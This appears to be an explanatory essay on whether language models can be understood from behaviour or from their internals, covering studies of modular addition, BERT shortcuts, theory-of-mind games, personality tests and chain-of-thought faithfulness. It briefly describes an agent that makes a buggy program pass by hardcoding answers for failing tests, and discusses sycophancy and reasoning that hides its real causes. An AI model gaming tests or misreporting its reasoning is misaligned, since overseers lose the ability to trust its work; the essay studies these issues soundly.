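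Holtzman and Tan also mention a case in which the insight came from looking inside the network. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered small networks that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. The networks used trigonometry to turn addition into rotation around a circle. A network that gets every sum right leaves no pattern of errors to interpret, so its answers alone would hardly have led anyone to this idea.

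They see the two approaches as complementary. Experiments with prompts reveal a systematic anomaly, and mechanistic work then explains it and suggests where to look next. But they speculate that we would know more about language models if these had really been black boxes, because researchers would have had to design better behavioural experiments. Nobody can check this, and even if it is true, it shows only that researchers have neglected behaviour.

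### What neuroscience could learn from a games console

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brains. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods of analysing brains to the chip in an old Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the right answer was known in advance. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on a few stored numbers and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as its behaviours.

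First they disabled transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might damage parts of a brain. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations like addition and aren't specific to any game, but a naive researcher could have concluded that one of them was dedicated to Donkey Kong.

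Recording the activity was just as misleading. Several transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, though none had a direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also reduced the whole chip's activity to six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of how the chip works, but finding them didn't explain how it processes information.

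The pixel result is a good reason to be wary of probes. A probe may pick up something as incidental as those transistors, so Wen and colleagues also needed to steer the model. The lesson for behavioural study is less clear, because Jonas and Kording didn't test any behavioural methods. Someone who only watched Donkey Kong would have learned about the game, which comes from the cartridge, but very little about the chip.

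Jonas and Kording's results support choosing the behaviour carefully. They suspect that disabling transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They also think one might be able to find the part that adds numbers, if one understood binary and could control what went into it. Researchers who study language models can set a model a single operation to repeat whenever they like, so they face much less of one of the main obstacles in Jonas and Kording's study. Jonas and Kording advise caution in generalising from a chip to a brain, but they defend the need to try out methods on systems that we already understand.

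In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues objected to a common belief among neuroscientists that the way to explain a behaviour is to switch neurons on and off and see which are necessary or sufficient for it. They thought careful analysis of behaviour was an equally important route to understanding. For example, they doubted that anyone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would realise that flight exists.

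Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, retell a more detailed example about weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark with an electric field. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid jamming each other. Scientists studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. Then they watched the fish hunt and realised that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produces much more localised ones. When they applied localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

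Krakauer has since told the podcaster Jim Rutt that by behaviour he means the actions an animal takes to pursue its goals successfully, and that he then wants to know the mechanism that explains them. So he thinks behaviour is necessary and comes first, but that neuroscience should still find the mechanism. It is hard to deny that behaviour is necessary for understanding language models too. Wen and colleagues could tell that they had found something like the carry only because altering it changed the digit.

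The claim that behaviour has to come first is more doubtful. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, points out that Krakauer and colleagues took their examples from behaviours that already had a good computational theory, which most behaviours lack. He describes research on prairie voles, which form lasting pairs. Many studies had suggested that the hormone oxytocin was important for this, but in 2023 Berendzen and colleagues bred voles without the oxytocin receptor and found that they preferred their partners about as much as ordinary voles did. The group later reported a clear deficit in these voles when the pairs had spent only six hours together instead of five days. The standard test had missed the difference, which the researchers found by altering the mechanism first and then varying the test.

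Froemke also doubts that adaptable species such as mice and humans have a natural behaviour for scientists to start from. Schoolchildren, for example, regularly memorise lists, though the task looks artificial. He thinks that highly artificial conditions may be needed to find an animal's limits, and that a theory may have to wait until those limits are known. McCoy and colleagues' ciphers are a good parallel, since few people ask a chatbot to decode text in which each letter has been shifted by 12 places.

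### Belief or mere acceptance?

Friedman and Duede apply Krakauer's argument to the search for beliefs inside language models. Some philosophers have proposed that an internal state counts as a belief if it is usually accurate, fits with the model's other beliefs, appears across many subjects and guides what the model does. To find such a state, researchers typically train a probe on the activations that true and false statements produce. If the probe sorts new statements correctly, they conclude that the model represents truth. One early probe failed on statements containing a negation, though later ones generalised better.

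Even a probe that sorted every statement correctly would leave a problem, because people also act on things they don't believe. A defence lawyer may privately think her client is guilty, yet treat his innocence as settled throughout the trial. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this attitude acceptance. Acceptance guides action, can concern any subject and has to be reasonably consistent, so it may pass most of the tests for belief. But it also depends on what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one situation to another. If the client asked to look after the lawyer's savings, she would stop treating him as innocent, even though she had learned nothing new about the case.

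We could look for the same difference in a language model by giving it identical evidence about a medicine in two conversations, one about writing an advertisement and the other about treating a sick child. If the model treats the medicine as effective only when writing the advertisement, that suggests acceptance. We could test for belief by changing the evidence and keeping the purpose fixed. Friedman and Duede argue that existing probes are too coarse to draw this distinction, and that researchers need to observe behaviour across many contexts.

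This is a fair criticism of probes trained on isolated sentences. But a researcher could run a probe during both conversations about the medicine, though Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself. The behaviour is ambiguous too, since the model might believe the same thing throughout and tell the advertiser what he wants to hear. A probe could help if it were reliable. A reading that stayed the same while the answer changed would suggest insincerity, and one that changed with the answer would fit acceptance better. But on some accounts, which Friedman and Duede mention, genuine beliefs are fragmented and vary with context, so neither method could rule out belief by finding a change between contexts.

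Goldstein and Levinstein, two of the philosophers whom Friedman and Duede criticise, think internal evidence is especially valuable for language models. They argue that we have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but perfect access to models' internals. But researchers still have to interpret what they record. Williams, for instance, discusses experiments in which a model chose a rhyming word in advance, but another possible rhyme still influenced how it wrote the line. He takes this as evidence that the model hadn't formed an intention, because an intention involves commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps a second one open. Researchers can't tell from the activations alone which reading is right.

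### Varying the conversation

As an alternative, Friedman and Duede propose ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis. They treat conversation, broadly understood, as a language model's environment and suggest four ways to vary it. Researchers can change the model's training or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They then record what it writes and which tools it calls. Researchers would still use mechanistic tools, but they would draw their hypotheses from the model's behaviour.

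Friedman and Duede want these experiments to be severe tests, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis would almost certainly fail a severe test if it were false. Suppose a model passes the twenty-item logic test if it gets at least 18 right. A model that guesses would pass about once in 5,000 attempts, so a pass is strong evidence that the model is doing more than guessing. Friedman and Duede also want a failure to show that the ability is almost certainly absent, at least in that context. The logic test doesn't meet this separate requirement. A model that gets 90% of such items right would fall short of 18 about a third of the time, so a failure favours guessing over 90% accuracy by only about 3 to 1.

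One of Friedman and Duede's examples of good practice is a study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and let them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the issue or read about it. When Geng and colleagues asked again, both the stated views and the choices had shifted significantly. This finding is useful to anyone who deploys a model in long conversations, and it required no access to activations. But it doesn't show whether the models had changed their beliefs or only what they accepted for the sake of the conversation. Friedman and Duede say the result can stand without any mention of belief. That is true, but the study then leaves open the same question that they criticise probes for not settling.

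They think behavioural analysis is necessary and should come first, and that for some practical questions it may be all we need. They don't expect results from one context to hold automatically in another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution. Cappelen and Dever come closer to claiming that behaviour is enough, at least for detecting mental states. According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever argue that mechanistic results are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They imagine a module that constrains what a brain does without being part of its neural circuits, so that recordings of neurons would never reveal it. A language model can't contain a module hidden in this way, because everything that affects its output passes through numbers we can record, though recognising the module among those numbers might still be very hard.

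*Interaction, not Dissection*, a preprint on the same debate, suggests that researchers stop trying to map a model's internal states and assign meanings to them. It describes interpretability methods as ways of manipulating a model to see how it responds. On this view, steering is an unusual kind of stimulus, and the changed answer is the thing to study. This is a reasonable description of a steering experiment, but it leaves out how assigned meanings help researchers predict results. Wen and colleagues expected cases near a carry boundary to flip more easily because they took the direction to represent the carry. Without that interpretation, they would have had no reason to expect this. The proposal also depends on white-box access, so it widens the range of behavioural experiments but still requires more than inputs and outputs.

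### Same score, different strategy

A more pressing problem for developers is that two AI agents can succeed equally well for very different reasons. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives the example of two agents that each get a buggy program to pass all its tests. One repairs the faulty logic, while the other only writes in the right answers for the failing cases.

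They put the problem formally. Let M be the score and φ the property we care about, such as robustness. If two agents a and b have M(a) = M(b) but φ(a) ≠ φ(b), the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds a measure B, calculated from what the agents do along the way, such that

φ(a) ≠ φ(b) ⇒ B(a) ≠ B(b).

For the two programmers, B might measure how large the edit was and whether it changed the structure of the code. In other cases, the researcher has to disturb the environment. Raffin and colleagues compared walking robots controlled by trained networks with robots that followed a simple fixed rhythm and ignored their sensors. The two did about equally well on the usual benchmarks, but when the sensors became noisy, the trained controllers got much worse and the simple ones kept working. Cherep and colleagues took the same approach with shopping agents, intercepting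 web pages and altering details such as prices and ratings. The agents were far more sensitive than people to every kind of detail the researchers altered.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests are necessary for evaluating agents, but they don't claim that such tests are enough. They regard mechanistic work as complementary because it can support strong claims about causes inside a system, though those claims are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. Their definition is also very demanding, since it requires B to differ whenever φ does. If two agents with different properties act alike in every trial, no measure calculated from those trials can tell them apart.

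## Can different mechanisms produce the same behaviour?

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines explanations when it fits two or more incompatible ones. Critics of behavioural study think a language model's answers always underdetermine explanations of how it produced them, because very different computations could have produced the same text. How serious this problem is depends on whether two systems agree only on the questions people have asked them or on every question anyone could ask. A better question may separate them in the first case, but not in the second.

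### A machine that only looks things up

The most extreme example is a thought experiment in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argued against the idea that being intelligent is simply being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagined programmers who write down every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense, then store the list in a machine. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

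This machine would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for an hour, whatever anyone said to it. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply beforehand. If he is right, sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence, even when we count what the machine would have said in conversations that never took place.

Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a list of conversations. Block considers an estimate on which there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. The list would then have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but it doesn't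 help someone who wants to know whether an actual language model works like this, because an actual model has to be physically possible. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores one reply to each thing the person might say. With fifty turns each, it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, while the weights of a large model take up only terabytes. If a model replies sensibly to an hour of unpredictable questions, it must be computing most of its replies from something far more compact than a list.

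So the thought experiment proves that behaviour doesn't settle how a system produced an answer, but not that we can learn nothing from the behaviour of real, finite systems. Block himself says that we normally judge intelligence by what a system does, and adds only that we can be misled. In his example, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and appears to be a genius, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. We could expose Jones by having him play one grandmaster at a time, without knowing anything about his brain.

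A more realistic worry is that a system might use a mixture of methods. Block suggests that a machine with a modest store of conversations and a few tricks might do as well as most people would in a long and boring test. Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist, shows how convincing simple tricks can be. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it picked out the word "father" and replied with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A language model might similarly answer some questions from memory, others with a shortcut and the rest by a more general method, and we could not tell from its average score how often it used each.

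### A hundred copies of BERT

In real models, identical scores can also conceal shortcuts. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) demonstrated this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned a hundred copies of it to judge how two sentences are related. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". All the copies started with the same BERT weights and were trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top.

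On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average, so they tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers then used a second test, made of sentences for which certain shortcuts give the wrong answer. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". When the subject and object were swapped like this, the worst copy scored 0% and the best 66.2%.

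A copy that scored 0% claimed an implication every time, as the shortcut predicts, whereas guessing would give 50%. The best copies did only modestly better than guessing, so the copies did not divide into some that had learned grammar and others that hadn't. The copies behaved fairly consistently on most of the other categories in the second test.

The standard test did not reveal this because its sentences came from the same source as the training sentences, where the shortcut usually works. If only one item in a hundred required knowing who visited whom, relying on the shortcut would lower a copy's score by at most one percentage point. McCoy and his co-authors think that training a network like BERT can end at many equally good points, and that which one it reaches depends on chance.

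BERT is an old model, and a model trained for one narrow task may be more prone to this variation than a modern one. But the study is arguably a better argument for behavioural work than against it. The hundred copies already behaved differently, and sentences designed to test for a particular shortcut revealed those differences without anyone examining the models' internals.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

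Researchers have found that small networks trained on modular (clock-face) addition can use different procedures to get the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock face with 59 numbers instead of 12. They describe two algorithms, both of which begin by placing the numbers evenly around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa. In the simplest arrangement, w is 2π/59, or about 6 degrees.

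One algorithm, the Clock, is the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had already discovered. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as

cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).

It then gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, and the highest score wins:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is greatest when c is the right answer, because the angle in the bracket is then zero or a whole turn.

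The other algorithm, the Pizza, never adds the angles. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 10 and 6 lies in the direction of 8, exactly opposite. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line, so the network only needs to find out which line the midpoint is closest to, as if it were asking which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni lies on. Its scores are

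score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. If the two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, the midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, so the method fails. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, so the factor is never zero and both formulas always choose the same answer. But for numbers 29 places apart, the factor is only about 0.03, and a little noise could change the result. The networks make up for this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders.

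There are only 3,481 possible sums, so we could test both kinds of network on all of them. If both answered every sum correctly, we would know all their answers but still not know which algorithm either used. This is the strong form of underdetermination, in which no choice of questions can reveal the algorithm.

The two networks do behave differently, however, if their scores count as behaviour. Zhong and colleagues found that the score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between a and b in the Pizza network but not in the Clock network. After they isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They confirmed the difference with white-box access by nudging the internal representations of the two numbers. In the Pizza network, nudging either number affected the scores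 in almost the same way, as one would expect of a method that averages them, whereas in the Clock network the effects were quite different. Someone who saw only the scores could also have told the networks apart, but would first have had to think of the Pizza algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to a network's design, especially to how much it could use attention (which lets a network weigh its inputs against each other), changed which of the two algorithms it learned. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

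The Clock and the Pizza may not be two different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers below 91 that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks' approximate version, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are neighbours on one of the rearranged circles, and the answer is the number that the groups from the different circles share. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both kinds of network and in plainer ones, with up to four layers. The number of different circles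 grew roughly with the logarithm of the size of the clock, as their theory predicts.

Two programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. Whether their programs do the same thing depends on how much detail we care about, and the same is true of neural networks. Marr's algorithmic level covers a range of descriptions, some coarser than others. Behavioural study may well identify the coarse description that two networks share but not the finer ones on which they differ.

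Large models may well differ in the same way. Showing this to the same standard would require a fairly full account of how two of them do the same task, and circuit tracing still leaves much of a single model unexplained, so most evidence about rival mechanisms in large models still comes from behaviour.

### Do language models reason about other minds?

The longest argument of this kind is about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. The usual test is a story about a false belief. For example, Anna puts her chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves it to a cupboard. Where will Anna look for it? The right answer is the drawer, although the chocolate isn't there.

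Kosinski reported that language models could pass tests like this one. Ullman then found that small alterations to the stories made them fail, and Strachan and colleagues later added further controls. These studies tested models from before 2025. Suppose the story is altered so that Anna watches Ben through a window. She should now look in the cupboard. A model that reasons about what Anna has seen will change its answer, but one that has learned how such stories usually end will still say the drawer.

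Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) sum up the literature similarly in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. Models often match or outperform people on the stories, but they fail on slightly modified versions and struggle when a task also requires complex planning. Sohail and colleagues therefore replaced the stories with games in which a player has to outwit an opponent.

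In one game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the player's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect the player's expectations. Sohail and colleagues fitted several cognitive models to the players' decisions. The simplest learns only which choice has been rewarded. A first-order model bases its choices on how often the employer inspects, and a second-order model also accounts for how the employer will react to the player's choices. Some language models played twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

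Sohail and colleagues then had the best-fitting cognitive model play the game to test whether it behaved like the player it was meant to describe.

| Player | Best-fitting model | Rounds worked (actual / simulated) | Rounds with a change of choice (actual / simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Second-order | 34% / 35% | 46% / 48% |
| GPT-5 | Second-order | 34% / 32% | 53% / 43% |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | Rewards only | 5% / 59% | 4% / 9% |
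| GPT-4.1, asked to predict | Second-order | 47% / 44% | 70% / 69% |
| DeepSeek, plain prompt | Rewards only | 1% / 66% | 0% / 7% |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict | First-order | 40% / 34% | 39% / 40% |

People, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with the longer prompt earned about the same, although GPT-4.1 changed its choice far more often than people did. The simulations also exposed two bad explanations. One was the rewards-only model of DeepSeek, which shirked in nearly every round when given a plain prompt. The rewards-only model fit these choices better than the other candidates did, but when it played the game, it chose to work two thirds of the time, and the other candidates were wrong too.

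The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of increasing sophistication, with arbitrary letters in place of the usual names. GPT-5 did better than people at every level and, unlike them, improved as its opponents became more sophisticated. Two explanations fitted its choices equally well. In one cognitive model, the player reasons through layers of what each side expects. In the other, called CHASE, the player keeps revising its estimate of how deeply the opponent thinks. The formal comparison favoured the first only because CHASE is more complex. Sohail and colleagues nevertheless used CHASE to estimate GPT-5's beliefs about its opponents and compare them with people's.

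This makes their claim that GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning to each opponent less certain than the scores. They also left out the 45% of rounds in which CHASE found no dominant belief. In the remaining rounds, agents that adapted correctly more often did not score reliably higher. GPT-5 may instead have looked for patterns in the moves, as one might in any sequence of letters, without considering what the opponent was thinking. None of the models that Sohail and colleagues fitted to this game seems to capture such a strategy. One could test this explanation by telling GPT-5 that the same moves came from a faulty machine and checking whether its play changed.

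The study's 2,099 model agents were repeated runs of a few models, so they provide less evidence than 2,099 independent agents would. Among the 67 people who played the employee, those with a higher weight on second-order beliefs changed their choices more and earned more, which is some evidence that the weight measures something real. The same check is not very informative for the language models, because runs of a single model were too similar.

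### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance complicates all these results. A model may fail at something it can do, or pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

GPT-4.1's play could be an example of either. With the plain prompt, it shirked almost every time, but when asked to predict the employer's choice, it earned as much as people did. Its weights were the same in both conditions. Perhaps it could already reason about the employer, and the plain prompt didn't elicit this ability. Or perhaps the longer prompt supplied the crucial step, so some of the credit belongs to the researchers who wrote it. If asking for an irrelevant prediction had improved its play just as much, we could at least say that the improvement didn't depend on being told to consider the employer.

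The same doubts apply to people's abilities. In the rock-paper-scissors game, people had three seconds for each choice and had to remember the earlier rounds, while the language models had no time limit and their prompts listed the last ten rounds. GPT-5's lead may therefore come partly from better conditions, and Sohail and colleagues concede that their design doesn't fully separate competence from performance.

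Block's definitions of "disposition" and "capacity" can make the distinction precise. A disposition is a set of facts of the form "if the input is i, the output is o". A capacity is a set of facts of the form "if the input is i and the system is in state s, the output is o". A clever person who pretends to be stupid has the capacity to answer well but not the disposition, since they would answer well if they wanted to. On this account, a claim about competence is partly a claim about inner states. A behavioural researcher can try to produce the right state with prompts and incentives, but if every attempt fails, they can't tell whether the system lacks the ability or was never in the right state.

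### Do better experiments remove the problem?

Most experimenters know that a single result can fit several explanations, so they add a control whose result is more likely under one explanation than another. The swapped sentences were such a control for the copies of BERT.

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) discuss when a language model that behaves like people can help explain how people think. They warn that a model can match human data closely on average and still fail on the few comparisons that the experiment was about. The result can also depend on how the researcher interprets the model's output. Some researchers treat a word's improbability as a proxy for how long people take to read it, but models assign very different probabilities to the same word, and larger models don't necessarily predict reading times better.

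They recommend testing an explanation on many related effects, and comparing models that differ in one known respect, such as their training or the removal of a part. An explanation that fits by coincidence is unlikely to pass both tests. This advice is sound, but it only helps researchers choose between explanations that somebody has thought of. A researcher who had never heard of the Pizza algorithm might have tested the Clock against a lookup table, found that the answers fitted the Clock, and stopped there. Removing a part also goes beyond behavioural study, because it alters the model.

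### Mechanistic explanations have rivals too

Researchers who can see every activation still have to choose between explanations. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues raised this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence singles out one explanation.

A network could detect whether exactly one of two switches is on by checking that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. It could also check whether only the left one is on or only the right one is. If a network does both and adds up the results, a researcher who isolates the first route will find that it reproduces every answer, and a colleague who isolates the second will find the same. The network still works if either of them removes one route, which might suggest that the route was irrelevant. The best explanation is that the network uses both, but neither researcher would learn that from their own experiment. Zhong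 and colleagues' networks containing several Pizza algorithms are a real example of this duplication.

Mechanistic researchers have also disagreed about how networks work even when they had all the weights. McCracken and colleagues recount that one team concluded that networks use a single general method for both modular addition and reordering lists. Stander and colleagues then reverse-engineered networks trained on the list task under identical conditions and concluded that they worked differently.

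Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, nevertheless think there is a single correct explanation. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the model's activations, layer by layer. By the second standard, the Clock is a bad explanation of a Pizza network even if it gets every answer right. This standard has an advantage over behavioural study because it tests an explanation against much more evidence.

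But their standard applies to a chosen set of inputs, so two explanations might match the activations on that set and differ on other inputs. It also doesn't specify how close the match has to be, which is part of the dispute over whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm. Looking inside a network can rule out explanations that are consistent with its answers. But we are then tempted to ask for more detailed explanations, which have new alternatives.

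### When the difference matters

Someone who will only use one of Zhong and colleagues' networks to add numbers below 59 has no practical reason to care whether it contains a Clock or a Pizza, because they can check every answer in advance. Nobody can do this for a language model, because there are far too many possible prompts, as Block's arithmetic suggests. The claim that two language models never behave differently is therefore a prediction about an enormous number of untested cases, and one good reason to believe it would be that the models work in the same way.

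Two systems that agree on every input may still respond differently to being changed. Zhong and colleagues reduced the representations in both of their networks to the three main circles. The Clock network still got every sum right, but the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. Someone who wanted to shrink one of these networks to save memory would therefore need to know which one they had.

Mechanism may also matter for whether a system thinks at all, though not every difference in mechanism does. Block imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose minds process information quite differently. He thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude that they aren't intelligent. He objects to the lookup machine because its processing lacks a certain richness, not because it differs from ours, and he admits that he can't say exactly what the richness consists of. So even a complete account of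 how GPT-5 plays rock-paper-scissors might not settle whether it has beliefs about its opponent. We would also need to know which kinds of processing amount to having a belief.

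## Can a model's statements about itself be trusted as evidence?

Unlike a rat or a games console, GPT-5 can be asked how it chose its moves in rock-paper-scissors, and it would probably give a fluent and plausible answer. But that answer is another output of the same network, which learned to write from a vast amount of text in which people explain themselves. Companies also train their models in how to talk about themselves.

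A model's claim that it considered its opponent's beliefs is evidence only if the model would be less likely to make the claim when it had not considered them. A claim it would make either way is not evidence, even if it is true.

### Personality questionnaires

People who report good self-control tend to take fewer risks, and links like this are a large reason psychologists trust personality questionnaires. They are evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) looked for the same links in language models. They gave twelve models questionnaires on self-regulation and on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models ranged from a Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Qwen3 with 235 billion,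 and all date from spring 2025 or earlier.

The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that some would lose them points. A word-association task measured stereotyping. To measure honesty, the researchers compared a model's confidence in an answer with its accuracy, and with its confidence when it reviewed the answer. To measure sycophancy, they posed a moral dilemma, then posed it again with a contrary opinion from the user, and checked whether the model changed its answer.

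About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. If the traits had no connection with behaviour, only about 5% should be, so the questionnaires may have picked up something. But only 52% of the significant links went in the direction that studies of people would suggest, and chance would give 50%, so a high score for agreeableness evidently didn't mean what it means in a person. The one clear exception was the large Qwen3, for which 82% of all links, significant or not, went in the human direction. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but both results could be chance.

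The comparison is problematic, however, because psychologists compare different people, whereas Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to repeated runs of each language model. Those runs differed only in the standing instructions, the temperature and chance. If a model's self-reported agreeableness barely changes between runs, it can predict little. Small differences between a person's answers on two mornings might not predict much either.

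Han and colleagues' last experiment partly answers this objection, because it changed the models' self-reports substantially. They used three kinds of prompt to tell models to take on an agreeable personality, then tested whether the scores predicted which models had received the instruction. An agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that a model had received it by between 37 and 81. For sycophancy, the multiplier was between 0.95 and 1.4. Similarly, a prompt that described the model as self-controlled raised its self-reported self-regulation but hardly changed its play in the card game. The prompts apparently changed how the models described themselves but had little effect on how they acted.

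### An anxiety score that depends on the interviewer

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They asked open questions from a list for therapists, such as what the client's early years were like, and reassured the models. The models replied with life stories that presented training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as a betrayal. Gemini described part of its fine-tuning as an adolescence with strict parents. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client.

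In one experiment, the researchers kept the questions the same and changed only the interviewer's manner. Each of the 100 sessions ended with the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety.

| Interviewer's manner | Average score | Sessions with a score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
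| Cognitive therapy (restates each answer in a new light) | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declines emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% |

The models named the questionnaire correctly in every session, so recognising it can't explain the difference in scores. The question format also affected scores. In an earlier part of the study, ChatGPT in extended thinking mode scored 12 when it saw one question at a time and 0 when it saw all seven together, while Gemini 3.0 Pro's score rose from 15 to 19. A clinic would stop using a test if its patients all scored 13 with a kind interviewer and 0 with a neutral one.

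Khadangi and colleagues doubt that role-play fully explains these answers, although it is the obvious explanation: the models were trained on memoirs and case studies, and a warm therapist prompts them to produce something similar. The same themes kept returning when the researchers removed parts of the scene. When they asked every question in a fresh conversation, the first answer contained 2.33 of the themes on average, the same as in continuous sessions. When they banned words like "training" and "safety filter", the share of answers with such terms fell from 17.1% to 1.1%, but the models still described the same things in other words. The themes also appeared in a performance review with no therapist. The researchers conclude that these models have a stable way of describing themselves, organised around training, evaluation and constraint, and that the interviewer's manner determines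 whether the description is emotional or technical. They don't claim that the models suffer, or that they have located this pattern inside the network.

Khadangi and colleagues' evidence counts against the idea that a model builds its story from nothing in each conversation, but it is much weaker against the idea that the model is role-playing. Chatbots are in fact trained, evaluated and constrained, and the models' training text describes this. A model playing the part of a chatbot would therefore mention these facts, whether the setting was therapy or a performance review. In Khadangi and colleagues' summary of ten tests, role-play fits three and gets a mixed or undecided verdict on the other seven, so none rules it out. A better experiment would give a model an unusual history that no public text describes, then check whether that history appeared in its life story.

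### Do models write down their real reasons?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This could be much better evidence than a questionnaire, because the model processes its own earlier text as it produces each new token, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer.

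Researchers often test the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question normally, then ask it again with a remark such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the remark presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The test needs only black-box access, provided that the company shows the reasoning, but the results must be corrected for chance. Suppose a model changes its answer to 9% of four-option questions when asked again without a hint. It would then land on the hinted option about 3% of the time by chance. If 30% of its answers switch to the hinted option when the hint is present, about one in ten of those switches has nothing to do with the hint, and a faithful chain of thought need not mention it.

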